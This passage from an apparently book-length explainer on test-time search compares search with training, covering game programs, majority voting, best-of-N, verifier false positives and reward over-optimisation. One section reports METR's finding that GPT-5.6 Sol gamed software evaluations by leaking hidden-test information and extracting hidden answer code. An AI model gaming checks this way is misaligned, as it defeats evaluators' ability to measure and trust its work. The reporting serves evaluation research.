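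A simple way around this is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. This worked surprisingly well in most of Brown and Sandholm's tests, but in one version of the game it raised exploitability from 41 to 397. Their better methods gave the opponent the option of taking what she could have earned elsewhere, and the best of them reduced exploitability in that version to 9.

### An exchange rate between training and search

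*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much additional search can replace a given amount of training in a game program, and vice versa. Jones used AlphaZero-style programs for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 models, using searches of 64 positions per move, and saved copies along the way to get players with very different amounts of training. He then had some of the copies play on a 9 × 9 board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions per move.

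A program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute to reach the same playing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position. With networks of equal size, a program that searches 450 positions per move would therefore be about as strong as one that searches 30 after ten times as much training, or two after a hundred times as much.

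Which option uses less total compute depends on how much the program will play. If the original training takes compute T and all later searches take I, the first program uses T + I, and the one with more training uses 10T + I/15. The extra training reduces the total only if I is more than about 9.6 times T. A program that will play millions of games should therefore get more training, while for a few important games, searching longer takes less compute.

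Jones had expected a given amount of compute to improve play much less at test time than in training, so he was surprised that the two could be exchanged at a nearly equal rate. He suggests the reason is that a search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that could arise.

His exact rate may well not apply elsewhere. The networks were tiny, and one with about 500,000 parameters could learn perfect play on the 9 × 9 board. Once a program plays perfectly, more training or search cannot improve it. Larger networks also take longer to evaluate each position. Neumann and Gros, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), point out that this can favour a smaller network when each move has a time limit. They studied AlphaZero programs for Connect Four and Pentago. If the pattern they found in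 those games also holds for Go, chess and shogi, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have reached higher ratings with the same training time by using much larger networks.

Jones's result partly supports the claim that better models make search unnecessary. For any fixed level of play, enough training can replace search. But anyone who wants the strongest possible program will use both training and search, unless the program already plays perfectly.

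### Grandmaster-level chess without search

A chess program from Google DeepMind seems to be strong evidence against the need for search. Ruoss and colleagues described it in a paper first titled "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Memorization cannot explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

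The network scores each legal move, and the program plays the highest-scoring one without examining the opponent's replies. The network's training data, however, came from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network then learned to predict those values.

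So the search happened before the games rather than during them. AlphaGo Zero's bare network also learned from training targets produced by search. These networks show that a model can learn much of what a search finds, but neither reached its strength without search.

The network was also weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. It scored 2,299 in the tournament, against 2,711 for Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move. The network's Lichess rating against other programs was also 2,299, almost 600 points lower than against humans. As possible reasons for this difference, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans tend to resign lost positions, that the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and that other programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They say it is unclear whether a larger network would close the gap to Stockfish, and that this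 kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than its teacher.

The program made one exception to the rule against search. The network had learned to score every forced win as 100%, so in a winning position it sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation matched, played Stockfish's choice.

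A learned evaluator can also detect features of a position that a deep search misses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) gives the example of a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. The paper's network found the only move that saved the game and evaluated the position as a draw. An engine that relies on its material advantage may search many moves ahead and still overvalue extra pieces that are useless against the fortress.

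### What games supply and most tasks lack

All these programs had exact rules, as in Sutton's board games, so they could try out moves without making them. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go strategy, but its designers gave it the legal moves in each position, the result of each move and the way to score a finished game. An assistant deciding whether to send an email has no such rules for how the recipient will react, and it cannot take the email back. A system can sometimes plan without being given the rules, as MuZero did, but MuZero still learned its model by playing a huge number of games in simulators that people had written.

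Trying a move also has to be fast. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, or a quarter of a millisecond each. If a programming agent had to run a one-minute test suite for each simulation, the same search would take more than 26 hours for a single decision. Tree searches with language models are usually much smaller. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 to 128 simulations as typical for mathematics.

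A game also ends with a clear winner, which gives the value function a definite result to learn from. Human scoring rules for Go, however, are ambiguous when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so AlphaGo Zero used stricter rules in its simulations. Wei and colleagues conclude from their survey that tree search helps language models most when a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding. Even then, the search needs a way to judge unfinished work, and half a proof is much harder to evaluate than a position in Go. This is one reason some attempts to add tree search to language models failed.

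## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A language model can search without judging unfinished answers. It answers the same question many times, starting from scratch each time, and a program compares the finished answers and returns one. The answers differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, favouring more likely tokens. The search succeeds if at least one answer is right and the program picks a right one.

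### The chance that one answer is right

The calculation for bug repairs with a 5% chance each works for any problem. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.02, a single attempt nearly always fails. But 0.98^100 is about 0.13, so a hundred attempts include a correct answer about 87% of the time. The average of this probability over the problems in a benchmark is the coverage, which many papers call pass@k.

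Coverage on a real benchmark usually rises more slowly than this, because p differs between problems. Compare two sets of 100 problems on which a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time on average:

| Attempts per problem | All 100 problems at 2% | 10 problems at 18.2%, 90 at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 26% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 88% |

In the second set, the model soon solves the ten easier problems, and further attempts at them are wasted. It then needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the coverage it reached on the first set with a hundred.

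In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived the expected shape of the average success curve. Let p be the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. When p is 2%, every 35 or so further attempts halve the chance of still having no correct answer. But if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so halving that share requires roughly doubling the total number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the problems with p close to zero determine how fast the average curve rises when k is large. On 128 maths problems, they found that the failure rate for each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average success rate rose much more slowly.

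### Coverage with thousands of attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Each SWE-bench Lite attempt was a whole session in which the model could browse and edit the code through a scaffold.

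An issue counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests, so a developer would need equally good tests to get the same result. Sampling could still save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

Sampling more answers doesn't help if the model has no chance of producing a correct one. The Pythia models, an older family, solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts per problem, possibly because their training data contained less code.

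### Majority voting

Coverage only requires the right answer to be somewhere among the samples. Without a verifier such as a test suite or proof checker, the simplest way to choose is a majority vote: group the samples by their final answer and return the most common one. This requires answers that can match, such as numbers, so it doesn't suit essays, which are practically never identical.

Voting greatly improved the results of Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported that its largest version solved 33.6% of MATH, a set of school competition problems, with one answer per problem, and 50.3% with voting among 64 answers. They attributed the gain to wrong votes being spread across many answers, since there are many ways to get a problem wrong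 but usually very few to get it right.

The gain from voting was 11 percentage points for the smallest Minerva model, 16 for the middle one and 17 for the largest, even though the largest used only a quarter as many votes. So voting still helped as models got stronger, at least within this family and compared with a single answer.

More votes soon stop helping, however. Noam Brown gave Minerva as an example, where the gains from voting flatten before 100 samples. With more votes, the result settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if any wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote returns the right one falls to zero as the number of votes grows.

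If the model gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time on the earlier problem with p = 0.02, a hundred samples will contain about 2 right answers and 30 copies of the wrong one. Ten thousand samples will contain about 200 right answers and 3,000 copies of the wrong one. Coverage rises from 87% to almost 100%, but the vote still returns the wrong answer.

More votes can even lower the score on a whole benchmark. Suppose the model gets half of a set of yes-or-no questions right 90% of the time and the other half only 40% of the time:

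| Votes per question | Easier half | Harder half | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 51% |

Accuracy rises at first because the easier half improves faster than the harder half gets worse. Once the easier half is nearly perfect, overall accuracy falls because the harder half keeps getting worse. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that with other mixtures of difficulty, the accuracy curve can change direction many times.

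Bradley Brown and colleagues measured how often voting fails to select a correct answer that the model has generated. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples per problem, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They selected answers by voting and by two methods that used a reward model (a network that scores answers). Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy with any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

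### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, a verifier scores N answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. A correct answer that appears only once can be chosen, though it would almost never win a vote. With a perfect verifier, best-of-N solves every problem for which at least one of the N answers is correct, so its accuracy equals coverage.

Bradley Brown and colleagues also tried a compromise, the weighted vote, which adds up the scores of the samples that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The three methods can each return a different answer. Suppose a model answers "12" three times with a score of 0.2 each, "15" twice with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, and "18" once with a score of 0.9. The vote returns 12, best-of-N returns 18 and the weighted vote returns 15.

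Best-of-N fails when the verifier gives a wrong answer the top score, and a larger N creates more chances for this to happen. In the experiment on MATH, both methods that used the reward model stopped improving at around 100 samples. Bradley Brown and colleagues also read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, and found that over 90% were sound. Most of the correct answers were therefore not lucky guesses, and a better verifier could have detected the sound reasoning behind them.

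### Fitting the search to the problem

The methods so far give every problem the same number of attempts, which wastes compute on easy ones. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) sorted the MATH problems into five levels by how hard they were for one of Google's PaLM 2 models, then looked for the best method at each level. One alternative to best-of-N was beam search, where the model writes several versions of the next step, a verifier scores them, and the model continues only from the best.

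On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, apparently because it exploited the verifier's mistakes. On the next two levels, it consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest level. Choosing the best method for each level nearly matched best-of-N while using about a quarter of the compute, for example 16 samples instead of 64.

This saving leaves out the compute needed to estimate each problem's difficulty. Snell and colleagues took 2,048 samples per problem to do that, eight times the largest budget in their comparison of search methods. They suggest that a practical system could reuse those samples in the search. But their result shows what a system could save if it already knew the difficulty, which it would not for a new problem. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best method also depends on the model and the verifier,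 so the choice may not carry over to another model.

Snell and colleagues also compared extra search with extra training. On easy and medium problems, a small model using search often beat a model 14 times larger that answered once, for the same total compute. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better. In Jones's Hex experiments, search could replace training at a steady rate over a wide range, but in Snell and colleagues' experiments, search was a poor substitute for training on problems where the small model almost never found a right answer.

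A simpler way to save compute is to stop sampling early, without estimating difficulty first. Suppose a program plans to take 100 votes, and after 60 of them the leading answer has 45 and no other has more than 4. The remaining 40 votes cannot change the winner, so the program can stop. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives a rule of this kind that always returns the same answer as the full vote.

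With a good verifier, a program can stop earlier, at the first answer whose score passes a threshold. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Using about two samples per puzzle, the threshold method beat voting with early stopping, no matter how many samples the vote was allowed. On GSM8K, its advantage over voting was clear only at small sample budgets.

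### Predicting what more samples would buy

Running 10,000 attempts on every problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the coverage curve from fewer attempts. They usually measure coverage for small k, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this often goes wrong because the points used to fit the line all come from the same samples, so they are not independent. The start of the curve also may not indicate its shape at larger k, when only the hardest problems are left.

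Their own method estimates how p varies across the benchmark. A problem with no success in 100 attempts might have a p of 1 in 200 or 1 in a million. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on every problem, and calculate coverage from it. They also give more attempts to the hardest problems, because at large k it makes no difference whether an easy problem's p is 25% or 75%. When checked against measurements from 10,000 samples per problem, their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, including one Schaeffer and Kazdan had proposed earlier that year. The method assumes that p stays fixed, so it does not apply to a system that learns from its failed attempts.

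For best-of-N, what needs predicting is the highest score among N answers, which depends on the upper tail of the scores. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, found that this tail looks like part of a bell curve even when the rest of the scores do not. They take a small number of samples, use only the best-scoring ones to estimate the bell curve's mean μ and spread σ, and predict

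best score = μ + σ · E(N)

where E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before.

Li and colleagues then use these predictions to decide which half-finished answer to continue. Suppose opening A leads to scores with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, while opening B leads to scores with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. B is better for a single attempt, but with 100 attempts the expected best score is about 2.5 from A and 1.75 from B, so A is better. A search that ranked the openings by average score, as AlphaGo Zero ranked moves, would choose B.

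One algorithm writes several openings, completes each a few times, and spends the rest of the budget on the opening predicted to score highest. It achieved higher scores than best-of-N with the same budget. The scores come from a reward model, though, so a higher score does not guarantee that more answers are correct.

### Many attempts or one long one

A model has to write a chain of thought in order, so a chain ten times as long takes about ten times as long to finish. For this reason, Noam Brown expects latency, the time a user has to wait, to eventually limit long reasoning. Ten separate attempts use about as much compute as one chain ten times as long, but they can run at the same time on different chips and finish much sooner.

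But parallel sampling can need far more compute than one long chain of thought to solve the same problem. Suppose a model has to find a route with 15 two-way forks, and a short chain has room to work out only five of them. The model has to guess the other ten, and it will get them all right about once in 1,024 attempts. A chain three times as long can work out the whole route. Each further fork doubles the number of short attempts needed. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) proves that long chains can have an exponential advantage of this kind on problems about whether points in a network are connected.

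Long chains also did better than voting in several experiments on language models. *L1* (2025) compared longer reasoning with voting at equal numbers of tokens, and voting was almost always worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models had to carry out long sequences of steps without a mistake. Chain of thought helped a lot, while voting with the same number of tokens helped only slightly.

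Gu, De and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. When they tested reasoning models on competition maths and programming, independent attempts beat sequential ones, in which the model saw one or more of its earlier solutions before trying again. They attribute the gap mostly to a lack of exploration in the sequential attempts. In one sequence, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program in the fifth, seventh and eighth rounds, although it kept failing the same test. The longer prompt was not the main cause, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not lower accuracy.

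But they compared equal numbers of solutions, not equal amounts of compute. The models used far fewer reasoning tokens when given earlier solutions, in some cases under 2,000 on average. Asking a model to try again is also different from letting it reason for longer on its first attempt. The result therefore does not contradict *L1*. When *The Sequential Edge* (2025) matched the compute, sequential reasoning beat parallel voting in 43 of 45 comparisons.

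Training can make repeated attempts more useful. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its own wrong answers. Its successive revisions narrowly outperformed the same number of independent attempts. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and independent attempts often worked best on hard ones. The model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the system still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the revisions.

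Sampling several short answers does not always save time over a single reasoning attempt. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight short attempts with one reasoning attempt on two sets of small programming tasks, using 40 prompts and the same type of chip. On MBPP+, the short attempts were almost as accurate and took less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, the single reasoning attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and 1.64 times faster. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems and found no method that was best in every case.

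### What carries over from one task to another

Bradley Brown and colleagues used essentially the same sampling loop for word problems, formal proofs, programming contests and software repairs, so sampling and comparing answers is a general method in Sutton's sense. How they recognised a correct answer still depended on the task. A program could check the proofs and the code, but the word problems had only an answer key, which a real user would not have. Creative writing, which they mention as a possible next step, has no single right answer.

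Better models can make the choice easier without a new verifier. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* used the tests visible to the model to choose among its programs. The share of problems solved after this choice was 12.5 percentage points below coverage without reasoning and 3.4 points below with it.

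## Checking answers, and when more search makes results worse

A search program produces many candidates and returns one, so it needs a way to tell which is best. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as finding the chain of reasoning p with the highest score V(p) among those the model can produce within its compute budget. The program has only this score to choose by, whereas training has a richer signal, a gradient that shows how to adjust every parameter. More compute lets the program compare more candidates, but it doesn't make V more accurate.

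### Exact, partial and learned verifiers

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that false negatives do less harm in repeated sampling, because the model can usually produce another right answer, whereas a false positive ends the search with a wrong one.

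A proof checker has no false positives because it tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, although it doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. The rules of a game determine just as exactly which moves are legal and who has won. Exact verifiers are rare elsewhere. Stroebl and colleagues list 20 papers that combine language models with verifiers, and the eight with an exact verifier all use a proof checker for mathematics.

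A test suite is only a partial verifier because it runs a program on a few chosen inputs. One task in HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises, asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also drops the decimal part of each number. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers, but it would turn 2.5 into 2.

Reward models are verifiers trained on examples to predict which answer a person would prefer, or whether an answer or a single step is correct. They can score essays and summaries, for which nobody can write an exact rule, but they may also learn to reward features that only correlate with good answers, such as length.

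The easiest learned verifier to obtain is the model itself. A program can prompt it to grade its own answers, or use its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Low perplexity means that the text resembles what the model would write, so a fluent mistake can have low perplexity too.

### How false positives limit repeated sampling

Suppose again that a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. A checker accepts every correct answer, but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 samples, about 20 are correct, and all of them pass. Of the 980 wrong samples, 49 pass. So only 20 of the 69 accepted answers, or 29%, are correct. With 10,000 samples, the checker accepts 200 correct answers and 490 wrong ones, so the correct share is still 29%.

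In general, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p · c / (p · c + (1 − p) · (1 − s))

where p is the model's chance of success on one attempt, c is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts (its completeness) and s is the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its soundness). The number of samples does not appear in the formula. What more samples do is make it likelier that the checker accepts something. If the program returns the first accepted answer, the results are:

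| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| 10 | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| 100 | 29% | 71% | 0.1% |

Coverage after a hundred attempts is 87%, so the model has usually found a correct answer by then, but the program mostly returns an earlier wrong answer that passed the checker. A checker that accepted only 0.5% of wrong answers would raise the limit from 29% to 80%. A better model would also raise the limit. With a 20% success rate and the original checker, 83% of accepted answers would be correct. Adding a second checker also helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but running the same tests twice doesn't help.

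A model that succeeds 30% of the time on a single attempt, with no checker, would therefore beat the weaker model even if the weaker model had unlimited samples. Stroebl and colleagues looked for this effect in real models. They used the ordinary tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of small programming tasks, as the checker, then ran the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to see which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had more false positives, and several of them could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The models are now old, but the inequality applies to any generation of models.

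On a whole benchmark, false positives also become more common as the number of attempts grows, because the easy problems finish first. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, whose values they took from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. It has 58% easy tasks, which the language model solves 87% of the time, and 42% hard tasks, which it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply:

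| Attempt | Easy tasks among those still open | Chance that an accepted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 84% |
| Second | 17% | 58% |
| Third | 3% | 42% |

If releasing a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the search should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. In experiments on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues found that five attempts or fewer were best for all four models they examined when a fault did four times as much harm as a success did good. In their simple model, when the harm was ten times the benefit, the best number was zero for almost every language model. However, the best number varies a lot between models. The false-positive rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. When faults did little harm, the Code Llama models could make many more attempts before the total harm outweighed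 the benefit.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Many verifiers score answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, and a program that returns the top-scoring answer tends to pick one that the verifier has overrated. Suppose every wrong answer has a true quality of 0 and the verifier's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. As in Li and colleagues' predictions for best-of-N, the highest score among ten wrong answers will average about 1.5, and among a hundred about 2.5. A correct answer with a true quality of 2 will usually outscore all ten wrong answers, but lose to at least one of the hundred.

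Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this effect to derive a limit on how many candidates are useful. They assume that each score is the true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise with spread σ. One candidate is correct, the other n − 1 are wrong, and the correct one is better by a gap Δ. The derivation has four steps:

1. The noise averages zero, so the correct candidate's expected score equals its true quality.
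2. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates has had the luckiest noise. For large n, its expected score is higher than its true quality by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), where log is the natural logarithm.
3. The correct candidate is therefore ahead on average only if Δ is greater than σ√(2 log(n − 1)).
4. Solving for n gives a limit of 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²) candidates.

The limit is about 8 candidates if the gap is twice the noise, and about 3,000 if the gap is four times the noise. Halving the noise can therefore make it worthwhile to search hundreds of times more candidates. The exact limits are higher, because the approximation in step 2 overestimates the bonus. For a hundred draws, it gives 3.0σ, while the true value is about 2.5σ.

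Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers in a beam search over steps of reasoning. At width k, the search keeps the best k of k² candidates at each step, so at width 1 it makes no selection. They ran three small models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One scorer was each model's own perplexity. The other was Math-Shepherd, a reward model that estimates whether each step is correct. The average success rates were:

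| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

A wider search helped all three models when it used the reward model, but with perplexity it helped none and seems to have hurt two. In one biology question, Mistral's search chose among 12 candidates. The wrong path scored −3.0405 and the correct one −3.0496, so the search chose the wrong path by a margin of 0.009. The top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of the 2,770 selections in that subject. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking for such narrow margins, which requires no answer key, before widening the search.

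The experiment gives good evidence that the scorer matters more than the width, but weaker evidence that search does harm. Llama's fall of 5.4 points is only about 1.5 times its standard error, assuming the two results are independent, and Mistral's fall is smaller. The experiment also doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They stopped at width 4, where one subject could take a week on a graphics processor, and found no point at which the reward model began to worsen results.

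More seriously, the derivation assumes one correct candidate however large the pool. In repeated sampling, a pool ten times as large contains about ten times as many correct answers. Suppose 20% of samples are correct at any pool size, true quality is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 1. An answer then has a 29% chance of being correct if it scores 1, 53% if it scores 2 and 75% if it scores 3. Taking more samples raises the top score, so the chosen answer becomes more likely to be correct, even though its score still exaggerates its quality.

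Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already made a similar point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, each additional point of score brings half a point of true quality on average. Noise of this kind makes the gains from search smaller than the scores suggest, but it can't make the results worse. More search makes results worse only if the scorer's errors grow among the answers it rates highest.

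### Reward over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues found such a decline. Measuring it with human judges would have taken a huge number of ratings, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people's real preferences. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, and used them as verifiers in best-of-n. As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answers first rose and then fell. Researchers call this fall over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the range in which raising the proxy's score lowers the true one.

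The gold score followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n.) The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's mistakes pull it down later. Quality peaks when d reaches α/2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

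| Answers per prompt | d | True quality gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, going from 100 answers to 60,000 uses 600 times as much compute and loses a third of the gain. The answers that best-of-n selects change slowly as n grows, so a test with a few dozen samples may not show the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. The predictions matched the results well.

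They attribute the decline mainly to unusual answers. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. This preference can be useful when choosing among ten answers, but among thousands, the top-scoring answer may be far longer than anything in the training data, and the extra length no longer improves it.

Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold scores. A larger language model did not solve the problem. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the smaller reward model overrated its answers by almost as much. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, but this limited evidence suggests that a better language model does not make up for a poor verifier.

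### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

The models in these experiments did not try to fool the verifier. Gao and colleagues thought theirs were too weak to manipulate the score on purpose, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

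METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often got its score in ways the tasks did not allow. In some intermediate submissions it included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. Its estimate depends almost entirely on how it counts these attempts:

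| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Leaving out the cheating does not solve the problem either, because it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions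 in response.

A search that stops at the first passing solution would make this problem worse. If a model honestly solves a hard task in 1% of attempts and finds a way around the tests in 4%, four out of five accepted solutions are cheats. Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models produced fewer false positives, but those false positives came from ordinary bugs. A model that can find weaknesses in a test suite can bring the false positive rate back up. METR adds that prompts and task wording affect how often a given model cheats.

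### Whether human knowledge has only moved into the evaluator

All of this supports the objection to the bitter lesson that search may have only moved human knowledge from the solution into the evaluator, rather than replacing it. A programmer who no longer tells the system how to repair a bug still has to write tests that define a repair. If the results depend so heavily on the quality of those tests, experts are still doing the work that Sutton expected computation to take over.

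Long before his 2019 essay, Sutton argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* that an AI system can build up and keep accurate only as much knowledge as it can check without human help. Many early chess programs contained rules about which moves to make in each kind of position. As programmers added more, the rules interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant repair. A program that searches can check a move by seeing where it leads. But Deep Blue could not check its hand-tuned scoring function, whereas TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring function.

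In a companion note from the day before, Sutton explains why builders usually leave verification out. In his example, anyone can tell a robot that the lunchroom is one floor down, but to verify this the robot must find the stairs, deal with closed doors and recognise the lunchroom. It also needs a separate test of whether it has arrived. He proposes defining knowledge by what the system can do with it. A robot that can try to sit down and measure its success can correct its own idea of a chair without a person labelling the chairs.

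**Checking can be easier than solving.** In Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, checking an answer takes only arithmetic, while solving the puzzle requires finding the right combination. A person can write the checker without knowing how to solve the puzzle, and the same checker works for every later model. So the objection is right that some knowledge remains in the evaluator, but it may be much less than a solution would require. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance, such as by writing an answer key.

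This reply fails when an answer is harder to check than to propose. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test. O'Reilly describes a similar problem with an AI-written biography of the programmer Tim Bray. It contained many subtle errors that only Bray would notice, and some of its cited sources did not support the text at all. An automatic check that every claim had a source would have missed this.

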